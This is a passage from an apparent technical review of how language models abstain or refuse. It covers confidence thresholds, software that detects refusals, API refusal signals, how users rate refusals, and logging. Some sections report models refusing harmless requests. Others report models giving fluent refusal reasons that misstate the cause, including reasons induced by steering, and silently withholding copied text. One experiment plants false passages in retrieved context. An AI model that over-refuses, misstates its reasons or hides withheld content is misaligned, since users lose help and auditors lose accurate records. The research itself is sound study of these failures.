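An instruction that described the actual problem worked much better than a general one about uncertainty. Changing the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 0.5 or 2 points made almost no difference. But a correct answer earned 4 points, so penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points justify choosing any option with more than an 11%, 20% and 33% chance of being right, respectively. All three penalties therefore favor answering unless the model is fairly sure that the option is wrong. As in the tests of R-Tuning on unanswerable questions, a model that always abstained would get a perfect result.

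### Thresholds and penalties in the prompt

Under Chow's rule, stating a threshold should let the operator control how often the model abstains. The scoring rule that Moon took from Kalai and colleagues gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and the threshold t for abstaining. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore has the same effect as raising the penalty λ from 1 to 9. A model that follows the rule should abstain more often as t rises, and should still decline any question it declined at a lower threshold.

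With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average abstention by 0.8 points. The rate was already 93% at the lower threshold, which left little room for an increase. But four other models started between 38% and 63%, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points. Without the line, the higher threshold lowered average abstention by 5.5 points. Across five thresholds, 13.5% of decisions on individual questions changed in a way that no fixed set of beliefs could justify under the rule. For one checkpoint, the share was 40%.

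Not knowing how likely an answer is to be correct explains only part of this. Moon also showed the checkpoints their own answers, told them the probability that each was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some relied partly on their own estimate instead of the probability in the prompt. The larger Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but the stated threshold still barely changed how often it abstained on its own answers.

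The main fault of the "I abstain" line was that the checkpoints abstained too often after it, but they chose well which few questions to answer. At a threshold of 0.5 they answered 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right, compared with 35% to 61% when they had to answer all 1,000. Moon compared their choices with those of software that used P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. At equal coverage, the answers the software selected were only 2 to 4 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance.

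Moon adjusted P(True) to match actual accuracy on labeled questions, then had software apply the threshold. At t = 0.5, coverage rose to 46% with a selective accuracy of 71%. This earned about 18 points per 100 questions at λ = 1, compared with 5 points for the "I abstain" line. The advantage was uncertain at t = 0.75. It also depended on suitable labels. When Moon adjusted P(True) on trivia questions and applied the same adjustment to PopQA at t = 0.75, the software did worse than the "I abstain" line.

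Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The models' abstention rates barely changed with the penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a test on which they were often wrong. Explicitly instructing the models to use their confidence when deciding had a negligible effect. When software applied Chow's rule to the models' stated confidence, every model's score on that test improved at penalties of 10 or more. But all ten scores stayed below 0, the score for always abstaining, because the models overstated their confidence. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%.

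### A decision field with retrieved documents

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested the instruction to abstain separately from the option to do so. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from two datasets using five retrieved passages. Every response was a JSON object whose "decision" field had to contain "answer" or "abstain". One prompt gave no guidance about abstaining, while another told the model to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information.

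The models could already use the field when the evidence was missing. Without guidance, Llama and Qwen answered fewer than 4% of such questions, and with the rule all three models answered at most 1%. Setiawan then replaced the correct answer in one passage with a false one, such as a different singer's name, and placed that passage among others that did not contain the answer. The models answered 58.2% of these questions on average without guidance and 41.6% with the rule. Most of the answers given under the rule repeated the planted error.

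With good passages, the rule reduced the share of questions answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the 378 answers lost, 54.2% had been wrong. About 43% of all answers given without the rule were wrong by a strict word-matching test, so the additional abstentions replaced wrong answers only slightly more often than random abstentions would have.

Asking the models to reason about the passages first lowered the answer rate on misleading passages only to 37.8% and increased needless abstention. It worked better to compare each answer with the model's answer without any documents and abstain when the two conflicted. The models then answered 13.3% of the questions with misleading passages, but only 33.4% of those with good ones. The original rule doesn't screen out convincing false passages because it tests only whether the passages contain enough information.

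### Do larger models use the option better?

Much of this evidence comes from small models, and some problems shrink as models get larger. Ling and colleagues compared Gemma 4 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning made the two smallest models use "Unknown" much more often on questions that had answers. This effect was largely absent in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters.

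Larger models also respond more to stated thresholds, although they do not follow them closely. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that Gemma 27B gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point rise in confidence offset only about 0.66 points of the stated threshold. According to Moon, they also found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%.

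In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told models how many points they would get for correct, wrong and refused answers, and let them refuse with the letter N. According to Moon's summary, frontier models (the most capable at the time) refused more as the penalty grew but did not maximize their scores. They chose better when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. Moon also cites a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds. All four still answered too often at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where they scored worse than a model that always abstains.

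A model can abstain on the right questions without adjusting how often it abstains to the threshold. In Moon's experiments, OLMo 2 32B scored well above always abstaining under the plain rule, yet its abstention rate went from 40% to 37% as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Stronger models also sometimes fail to abstain when they should. On mathematics questions without a right option, GPT-5 chose a wrong one in 10.2% of the cases it had previously solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 19.4%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 8.6%, though Kim and Jung had to exclude about a quarter of its responses.

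None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026. An operator can test such a model with a few hundred labeled questions. Stating two different thresholds shows whether the number of abstentions changes, and asking for a guess after each abstention shows what answer the model withheld.

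## Can software tell that a model has declined?

Software can misread a model's prose when checking it for a decline. It doesn't have to interpret prose if it reads a token or an API field instead, but that signal may not match the text, and some declines come without one.

### Searching for phrases

The simplest detector searches a response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 responses that 32 models gave to requests for toxin designs. Two people labeled each response as a refusal or an answer and settled disagreements by discussion. The list caught 53 of the 94 refusals (56.4%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 106 answers. Most of the 41 missed refusals used indirect language.

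Yang and colleagues labeled 50 responses from a reasoning model to harmful instructions. Matching responses against their list of refusal phrases caught only 36% of the refusals but didn't mistake any answers for refusals. By contrast, Joad and colleagues found that phrase matching agreed with people on 90.0% of responses to XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that resemble each other.

The 56.4% and 36% are shares of the refusals, whereas the 90.0% is a share of all responses, including answers, which phrase lists mostly label correctly. Across all responses, Quan and colleagues' list was right 77.5% of the time and Yang and colleagues' list 68%, both still well below 90.0%.

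How well phrase matching detects refusals depends partly on how models word them. A short list of phrases works well for a model that nearly always opens with "I'm sorry, but I", as one Qwen model did in tests by Howard and colleagues. It works badly for a base model, which has been pretrained but has not learned to follow instructions. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured a base Gemma model's rate of needless refusals on XSTest as 0.4% with phrase matching and 3.2% with a safety classifier. The paper attributes the difference to base models not reliably using the listed phrases.

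The result also depends on which responses are tested. Joad and colleagues calculated the 90.0% after leaving out the 49 of 450 responses on which their three annotators disagreed. With those included, phrase matching agreed with the individual annotators 84% to 88% of the time.

A list can also be too broad. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat requests from cybersecurity defenders, used patterns that cover ethics disclaimers and misuse warnings as well as apologies. The patterns flagged half of 200 responses, more than the human annotators did. Some of the excess probably came from responses that warned against misuse and then answered in full.

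The patterns in that study agreed with the annotators' majority on 80.0% of responses. Because they flagged exactly half, labels assigned by coin toss would have agreed with them 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Phrase matching scored 0.54 in Quan and colleagues' test and 0.80 in Joad and colleagues' test.

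### Responses that are neither refusals nor answers

People also disagree about whether some responses are refusals. In one of Joad and colleagues' examples, a user asks where to take a friend for dinner, and the model asks what food the friend likes. In another, a user wants to "annihilate" bed bugs, and the model replies that as an AI it can't give specific pest control advice, then offers general information. The annotators were divided on both responses, while WildGuard, a refusal classifier, labeled both as refusals.

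WildGuard agreed with people on 96.3% of the undisputed responses. It agreed on only 89.5% of all 450 when the majority label was used for the disputed ones, which means it matched the majority on only about a third of those.

Researchers handle such cases with written rules, which differ between studies. The table compares some from *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) and the CoCoNot instructions that Jain and colleagues followed.

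| Response | How researchers count it |
|---|---|
| Talks around the request without giving any substance | Refusal in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* |
| Gives a disclaimer, then what the user asked for | Answer in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*; some qualified answers are refusals under CoCoNot's rules |
| Offers a safe alternative | Refusal in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* |
| Asks for missing information | Ambiguous in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* |
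| Is empty or gibberish | Refusal in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*; excluded from the human check by Howard and colleagues |

Two refusal rates are comparable only if they use the same rules for what counts as a refusal. An operator can choose these rules according to what the software does next. A clarifying question, for instance, needs no fallback because the user can reply. An empty response may need one even though the model has not refused anything.

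### Classifiers and language model judges

A trained classifier learns to recognize refusals from labeled examples. A language model judge is a general-purpose model that receives the response and written instructions. The SORRY-Bench judge, which Quan and colleagues used in their main experiment, is a small language model fine-tuned on human labels, so it counts as a trained classifier. They also tested GPT-4o as a judge.

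*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) similarly compared a judge's labels with human labels on 100 responses. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two judges on 100 responses, mostly of types that judges were likely to get wrong, such as long refusals. The judges agreed with each other on 89. Howard and colleagues took a majority vote among three judges, including WildGuard.

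| Detector | Agreement with people | Answers counted as refusals | Refusals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 phrases (Quan and colleagues) | 77.5% of 200 | 4 | 41 |
| SORRY-Bench judge (Quan and colleagues) | 90.0% of 200 | 13 | 7 |
| GPT-4o (Quan and colleagues) | 94.0% of 200 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama Guard (Yang and colleagues) | 86% of 50 | 3 | 4 |
| One judge (*You Shouldn't Have Asked*) | 95% of 100 | 5 errors in total | |
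| Two judges that agree (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*) | 91.0% of 89 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of three judges (Howard and colleagues) | 90.0% of 50 | 5 | 0 |

Most of these detectors agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Quan and colleagues' two annotators agreed 90.5% of the time, and pairs of annotators in Howard and colleagues' test agreed 82% to 90% of the time. Howard and colleagues' panel was right on all 39 responses where the three annotators were unanimous. Its five errors were all on responses where the annotators had split two to one.

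The two-judge and three-judge systems mostly erred by counting answers as refusals, while the judge that Jain and colleagues used erred the other way. It mislabeled 13 CoCoNot responses in their sample, 12 of which were qualified answers that it marked as answers but the instructions counted as refusals. One operator's monitor could therefore overstate the refusal rate while another's understated it, even if both judges agreed with people about 90% of the time.

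Two judges can also share the same mistakes. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* tested models in English and five Indian languages. Its main judge agreed closely with a second judge in every language, with a kappa of at least 0.86. In four of the Indian languages, native speakers who reviewed 320 of the main judge's labels also agreed with it closely (0.85 to 0.91). In Telugu, the native speaker rejected 68 of the 320 labels, and kappa fell to 0.56. Four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. Comparing the judges only with each other would not have revealed the problem.

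Some classifiers measure something other than refusal. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, detects unsafe content, as Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring What Matters*. A safe response to a harmful request is usually a refusal, so Llama Guard did well in Yang and colleagues' test. But answering a harmless request is as safe as refusing it, which may be why Llama Guard usually found fewer needless refusals than phrase matching did in the fine-tuned models in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*.

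Goh and colleagues, who work for Singapore's government technology agency, tested two chatbots before their public release. The chatbots responded quite differently because they were configured differently. A language model judge detected refusals most effectively, and the same judge worked for both chatbots. The researchers advise other organizations to check any detector against human labels from their own application. Cost also affects the choice of detector. Quan and colleagues chose the SORRY-Bench judge over the more accurate GPT-4o because they had about 20,000 responses to classify and would have had to pay for each call.

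### Detecting a refusal from the first token

These detectors read text the model has already written. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) instead try to recognize a refusal from the probabilities of the first token, before the model writes anything else. If the model is about to refuse, the serving software can stop it or pass the request to a cheaper model, which saves computation.

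One study used about 3,000 chats of four types: harmful requests, ordinary requests, greetings and thanks. It recorded the model's first-token log probabilities for each chat. To classify a new chat, the software finds the three recorded chats with the most similar values and takes the most common type among them. Across seven models, the F1 score for refusals was between 0.987 and 0.999. The method worked even for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose APIs return only the 20 most likely tokens.

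However, the labels came from the type of prompt, so every harmful request counted as a refusal even if the model answered it. The scores therefore show that the first token separates harmful requests from other chats, but not how well the method detects harmful requests that the model answers, which are the ones an operator would most want to know about.

Two further observations suggest that the first token reflects declining and not just harmful content. Some ordinary requests lacked the text they referred to, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below. Their first-token probabilities were close to those of the refusals because the model could not do the task. Kainan and Zychlinski also asked small models for a Black Forest cake recipe, with and without a system prompt that forbade giving one. The prohibition moved the probabilities towards those of the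 refusals. Since the requests with missing text also had probabilities close to those of the refusals, the method may not distinguish abstaining from refusing.

For the reasoning models, Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty thinking section and looked at the first token after it, so their results do not cover models that think before answering. An operator also needs a separate set of recorded chats for each model, because token probabilities are not comparable across models. The first token is also not enough to classify a response that opens with a disclaimer and then answers the question.

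### When the token and the text disagree

A refusal token, the first token of a response, explicitly signals that the model is declining, but the text after it may not match. Jain and colleagues compared the tokens with a language model judge's verdicts on the CoCoNot test set.

| First token | Judged a refusal | Judged an answer | Text does not match the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| [refuse] | 1,019 | 29 | 2.8% |
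| [respond] | 46 | 277 | 14.2% |

The counts cover 1,371 of the 1,379 requests, and the token and the text disagree in 75 cases, or 5.5%. Software that relied on the token would send 29 answered requests to a fallback and treat 46 refusals as answers. An operator who counted [refuse] tokens would still report 1,048 refusals, close to the judge's 1,065, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

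Many of the 29 answers that followed [refuse] were responses to humanizing requests. For example, when asked for its personal opinion on climate change, the model said that it had no opinions and then described the scientific consensus. Jain and colleagues consider this response appropriate and note that the model omitted the disclaimer when the token was absent. In such answers, the token correctly marks the opinion as withheld but wrongly implies that the model gave no information.

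The judge's errors make these figures uncertain. It disagreed with human labels on 13 of 150 responses (8.7%), more than the 5.5% of cases in which the token and the judge disagree. Some of the 29 answers may be the kind of qualified answer that the judge tends to mislabel. If the judge is wrong equally often here, the token disagrees with the correct label in between 3.2% (8.7 − 5.5) and 14.2% (8.7 + 5.5) of cases. Only human labels for this model's responses could narrow the range.

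The rates also depend on the test. The model should decline nearly three quarters of the CoCoNot requests, and the rest resemble those it should decline. In ordinary use, most requests that receive [respond] would be easy to answer, so probably far fewer than 14.2% of them would be refused.

The mismatch can grow when the operator overrides the model's choice of token. When [refuse] was switched off in the XSTest experiment, the model still refused most of the unsafe prompts, but software that read only the tokens would have recorded no refusals.

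### What deployed APIs report

Commercial APIs have their own signals, but they use the word "refusal" for different events. Every successful response from Anthropic's API includes a stop_reason field, which gives the reason the text ended. The value end_turn means that Claude finished normally. The value "refusal" marks only interventions by safety classifiers, according to Anthropic's guide to handling refusals, although Anthropic's list of values describes it more broadly as "Claude declined to respond". Refusals that Claude writes itself, and answers such as "I don't know", should therefore end with end_turn.

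A developer who checks only for this value will detect the classifiers' interventions but none of Claude's own refusals. Yet in a guide to its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, Anthropic calls this check "the simplest way to detect when the model declines a request".

A second field, stop_details, normally gives the policy category and an explanation for an intervention, and is null for every other stop reason. The classifier can interrupt Claude after it has started writing, so the response may contain the beginning of an answer. If the operator's program displays text as it arrives, some of it may already be on the screen when the stop reason appears, which happens only in the message_delta event. A program that treats any response with text as an answer would miss the refusal.

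The signal also varies between Anthropic's products. In Managed Agents, a service in beta, a refused turn can have the stop reason end_turn, and stop_details can be null. Anthropic therefore tells developers to check both fields and treat the turn as refused if either contains "refusal".

OpenAI's refusal field marks a refusal by the model itself, whereas Anthropic's stop reason marks an action by a separate classifier. OpenAI's *Class ResponseOutputRefusal*, a reference page for programmers, describes "a refusal from the model" and a text field that contains the model's explanation. Because OpenAI limits the field to safety refusals, a model that lacks the information to answer has to use an escape value, if the operator's schema has one.

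A refusal or a response cut short by the length limit may not fit the operator's schema, so a program that treats every badly formed response as a refusal would count some unfinished answers as refusals. It should instead check the refusal field first, then whether the response is complete.

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service that offers models from several companies. Amazon's *MessageStopEvent* lists nine stop reasons, and as of March 2026 "refusal" was not among them. The closest were guardrail_intervened and content_filtered. The documentation of Strands Agents, another toolkit for building agents, lists similar values. One means that a guardrail policy stopped the text, and the other means that safety mechanisms filtered the content. The toolkit lists "refusal" separately, for when a streaming classifier intervenes. If an operator moves a program to Bedrock and it still checks only for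 "refusal", the program may report that refusals have stopped when only the label has changed.

### What a monitoring system would count

As a hypothetical example, suppose an operator sends 10,000 requests a day to an API that works like Anthropic's. Input checks reject 20 with an error code, classifiers stop 80, the model refuses 200 in words, and it answers the other 9,700. Anthropic lists all three kinds of event as refusals, so the operator gets 300 refusals a day.

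A dashboard that shows only error rates would report 20, because the 80 classifier refusals arrive with HTTP status 200, which means success. A program that also checks the stop reason would find 100. To find the other 200, the operator has to classify the text of 9,900 responses. The table applies the error rates that Quan and colleagues measured.

| What the operator checks | Requests flagged | Refusals among them | Refusals missed |
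|---|---|---|---|
| Error codes | 20 | 20 | 280 |
| Error codes and stop reason | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Both, plus the 31 phrases | 579 | 213 | 87 |
| Both, plus GPT-4o as judge | 462 | 279 | 21 |
| Both, plus the SORRY-Bench judge | 1,475 | 285 | 15 |

The phrase list missed 44% of the refusals in the original test, but here it more than doubles the number of refusals that the operator would report. Answers outnumber written refusals by almost 50 to one, so a detector that wrongly flags 4 of every 106 answers produces 366 false alarms. Even GPT-4o wrongly flags slightly more answers (183) than it correctly flags written refusals (179). There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because answers to everyday questions contain fewer warnings and disclaimers than answers to requests for toxin designs.

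An operator who only needs the overall rate can correct for these errors. Let p be the true share of refusals among the texts, r the share of refusals that the detector catches, and f the share of answers that it wrongly flags. The share of texts that it flags is then

q = r × p + f × (1 − p)

which gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

The phrase list flags 479 of the 9,900 texts, so q is 4.84%. With r = 56.4% and f = 3.77%, the estimated refusal rate p is 2.0%, which is correct. If the human check had found 2 wrongly flagged answers among the 106 instead of 4, f would be 1.89% and p would be 5.4%. When refusals are rare, the estimate depends heavily on f, so the operator should have people label many ordinary answers as well as refusals.

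The correction does not identify which responses are refusals, so it can't trigger a fallback. To find them, the operator could have people or a second judge review the 362 texts that GPT-4o flags, far fewer than 9,900. The 21 refusals GPT-4o missed would still pass as answers.

Even a count of stop reasons can be misleading. Anthropic warns that a conversation will keep producing refusals until the developer removes or rewrites the message that triggered the first one, so a single message can add several refusals to the count. If the operator automatically retries refused requests on another Claude model, the user may receive an answer and never learn of the refusal. A monitor should therefore record each attempt under the original request, so that the operator can separately count interventions, affected requests and users left without an answer.

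## What does a stated reason for declining tell users and auditors?

An abstention token records that a model declined, but users often want to know more. A verbal refusal can explain why, correct a false premise, answer part of the question or suggest another source. If a user asks when Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, a model can reply that he won only one, whereas a bare [IDK] would leave the user believing he won two. An auditor who later reads the reply in a log needs to know whether the stated reason is what led the model to decline.

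### How models word their refusals

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* classifies refusals by the reason they give and by their wording. It tested 16 models on 200 harmful requests each. The models declined 77% of the requests and answered 17% in full and 4% in part, while safety filters blocked most of the rest. The table shows the reasons the models gave when they declined.

| Reason | Share | Typical content |
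|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 70% | The request is harmful, illegal or wrong |
| None | 23% | The model will not help |
| Policy | 6% | The provider's rules forbid it |
| Inability | 1% | The model lacks the information, tools or abilities |

Three older models usually gave no reason for refusing: GPT-4o (92% of its refusals), Llama-3.1-8B (77%) and Llama-3.1-70B (68%). Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals. This difference in wording does not show that ethics played a part in one model's decisions but not in another's.

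OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. A detector that searches only for "I'm sorry" would therefore miss nearly all refusals by the newest of these models. Searching for phrases such as "I can't" still helps, because 90% of refusals across the 16 models openly rejected the requested action.

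About 55% of refusals also offered help with something else, and 39% supplied a substantive alternative straight away. But about 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm described the request as wrong, which could make someone in distress feel more ashamed. The study examined only the models' wording, so it cannot show how users react.

### How users receive them

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated 3,840 chatbot responses. Each participant read a question, an assigned motive for asking it (harmless or harmful) and a prepared response. The table gives average ratings on 1-to-7 scales, calculated from the study's regression results.

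| Response | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Bare refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Partial answer | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |

Adding an explanation to a bare refusal raised satisfaction ratings by about 0.8 points and transparency ratings by about 1.5 points. Partial answers scored even higher. Participants rated them slightly more transparent than refusals with an explanation, even though they were deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing, so users' ratings are poor evidence of how transparent a response is.

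The questions may also have made refusals look worse than they usually do. All of them had harmless wording, such as "How do vaccines work?", and most people would find it unreasonable to refuse to answer such a question. The assigned motive had almost no effect on the ratings.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied abstention, which they call refusal. Each of their 599 participants rated 18 prepared responses to general questions. Depending on the group, zero, two or four of these were abstentions. Half of the rest were correct and half were false. Some groups also saw a reason for each abstention, either that the system had found too little information or that the information conflicted.

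With two abstentions, giving a reason raised users' average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers assigned the reasons themselves without checking what any model knew, so an explanation can make users more satisfied without being true.

Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with abstentions, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones. On a satisfaction scale where abstaining scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1, a false answer scored about 0.7, which corresponds to a penalty λ of −0.7. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would therefore reward it for guessing. Abstaining also did not make the system's other answers seem more accurate. A few abstentions did little damage to the system's reputation,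 since the groups' overall ratings of it did not differ detectably.

In real chats, the effect of a refusal on whether users re-engage varies between models. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used public logs from 15 models to compare nearly identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes did not. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal lowered the re-engagement rate by 3 to 17 percentage points. The others showed no clear effect. One model had an apparent increase because persistent users retried the request.

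### Between answering and declining

Much useful behavior lies between answering and declining, so a token with only two values may not describe it well. OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages such behavior. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the need for this training with two questions that ask for the same details about the electrical equipment for igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded question but refused the blunter one in a single sentence. GPT-5, which had received the new training, withheld the details from the neutral question and pointed the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed professionals.

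The training begins with examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, in which each response earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores range from 0 to 1. In an invented example, complete instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general guidance scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the guidance. A refusal can also earn a high reward if it suggests good alternatives, because the helpfulness score includes indirect help.

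To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the models' responses to prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of responses safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. However, an automatic grader rated the safe-completion model slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help.

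A developer could, however, give each of the three kinds of response its own token, as Jain and colleagues did for each category of declining. A program that reads the token for partial answers could show the response to the user and search for the missing part.

Even a two-way token can accurately label some responses that fall between full compliance and a bare refusal. If a response withholds everything the user asked for but offers something else, [refuse] is accurate, and the developer can make the text after it as helpful as they like. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly uses steering to add explanations and alternatives while preserving the model's decision to refuse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, such alternatives were much more common than partial answers, but its prompts were harmful. Ambiguous requests like the firework question probably lead to more partial answers.

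Partial answers are harder to label than refusals. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three language model judges assessed translations and summaries. They agreed almost perfectly on refusals (kappa of about 0.98) and less closely on added disclaimers (0.75 to 0.80), but could not consistently judge whether a model had sanitized the content. Detailed rules can help. After three rounds of practice and revision, two people applied the rules of *You Shouldn't Have Asked* to 100 responses and agreed every time on whether the model had answered in full, in part or not at all.

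### Reasons as audit evidence

An auditor can count category codes without interpreting prose. If declines with the code "missing document" triple the day after an operator changes its search index, an engineer knows to check the index first. Anthropic's stop_details field already provides a category when a safety classifier intervenes.

A code can also give the wrong category, or only one of several that apply. For instance, a request for stock recommendations fits two of Jain and colleagues' categories, but software that records only the most likely category token omits one of them. The recorded category may not be decisive, because the model might still decline if only the other one applied.

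A written explanation can mention both grounds, but it can also misstate the cause. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals. In one of these, it refused to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, which was longer than about 97% of the pages, but the same model had repeated a longer page in more than 380 cases.

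The researchers then cut such pages to 19,000 characters, about the median length, and asked again. The model repeated some of the shortened pages, so length may have been the real obstacle for those. It refused others again, still citing length. Some refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's license permits copying with attribution, and a few cited both length and copyright.

Counting the refusals on each topic revealed changes that OpenAI had not announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, though only two pages accounted for the increase.

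Such changes can be partly random, because a model may refuse a page one week and repeat it the next. GPT-4.1 did both for 5.6% of the pages, while its average refusal rate was only 3.9%. Dai and colleagues therefore sent some requests 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had not refused that page before. It never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased.

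Models also withheld text without disclosing it, for instance by replacing or removing passages. Dai and colleagues left these responses out of their refusal rates. GPT-5's lower overall refusal rate (1.2%, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1) may therefore partly reflect refusals that had become harder to detect.

### "I can't know" and "I won't" inside the model

A stated reason would be more credible if models represented a lack of knowledge and a forbidden request differently before they wrote anything. Son and colleagues looked for such a difference in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 213 sets of four prompts. Each set contains a question the model cannot know the answer to, a request it should refuse for safety reasons, and a similar but acceptable version of each. For each kind of declining, they computed a direction in the activations, as for steering, from the declined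 prompts and their acceptable versions. The cosine similarity between the abstaining and refusing directions, which would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were perpendicular, peaked at a layer where it was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. At these values, the part that the two directions share makes up 85% to 90% of the squared length of each.

The overlap was asymmetrical. A classifier trained to separate unsafe requests from safe ones also separated unknowable questions from answerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the knowledge questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety requests, where guessing would give 50%.

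The two grounds separated sharply only in the last layers. There, the shared direction favored words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions distinguished words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to declining and then specifies the grounds. The last layers run before the model writes its first word, so a category token at the start of a response could in principle reflect this distinction.

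"I can't know" and "I won't" are thus partly distinct inside these models. However, Son and colleagues kept only clear cases, in which all six models declined the two prompts they should have declined and answered the other two. The results do not show what happens when both reasons for declining apply to the same request.

Son and colleagues also used steering to change the stated reason. With one pair of prompts, a knowledge-specific direction produced language about uncertainty and a safety-specific one produced language about harm. Khindkar and Povarova steered Gemma-2-9B's refusals towards the vocabulary of safety. Random directions of the same strength did not have this effect, so a general disturbance of the model is an unlikely explanation. Steering refusals of harmful requests towards phrases such as "as a language model" worked much less well.

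They also strengthened internal features associated with harmful requests while the model responded to 50 harmless questions. It refused eight of them, and one refusal called learning a language "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". When they strengthened features associated with questions about the model itself, it declined seven, with phrases such as "I'm a large language model". The explanations were fluent but wrong, because the researchers had caused the refusals. These experiments show that a model can produce a plausible reason that has nothing to do with the request. They do not measure how often ordinary explanations are wrong, and they compare harm with self-reference, not with missing knowledge.

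### What to put in the log

A useful log entry records the decision separately from the reasons for it. Suppose that a user asks a clinic's chatbot for a doctor's home phone number. The entry might look like this (all values are invented):

| Field | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Declined | How often the system answers, answers in part or declines |
| Source | The model and its version, not a safety classifier | Whether a change followed an update |
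| Probability | 0.83 for declining, with a threshold of 0.50 | Whether another threshold would have changed the decision |
| Category | Private information 0.52, missing information 0.31 | Whether a second ground was nearly as likely |
| Text shown to the user | "I don't have a home number for Dr. Reyes, but the front desk can take a message." | Whether the user received the same reason |

In this entry, the most likely category is private information, but the reason given to the user is that the number is missing. The auditor can test the stated reason the way Dai and colleagues tested length, by removing the obstacle and asking again. On a test copy of the system, the auditor could add an invented home number to the chatbot's documents and repeat the request several times. If the chatbot still withholds the number, the missing number was probably not the deciding reason.

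## What happens when the output format leaves no way to decline?

A log can record a decline only if the model had a way to express one. Many operators have a model fill in a form, and some forms have no place for "I don't know". A model that doesn't know the answer then has to invent a value or break the format.

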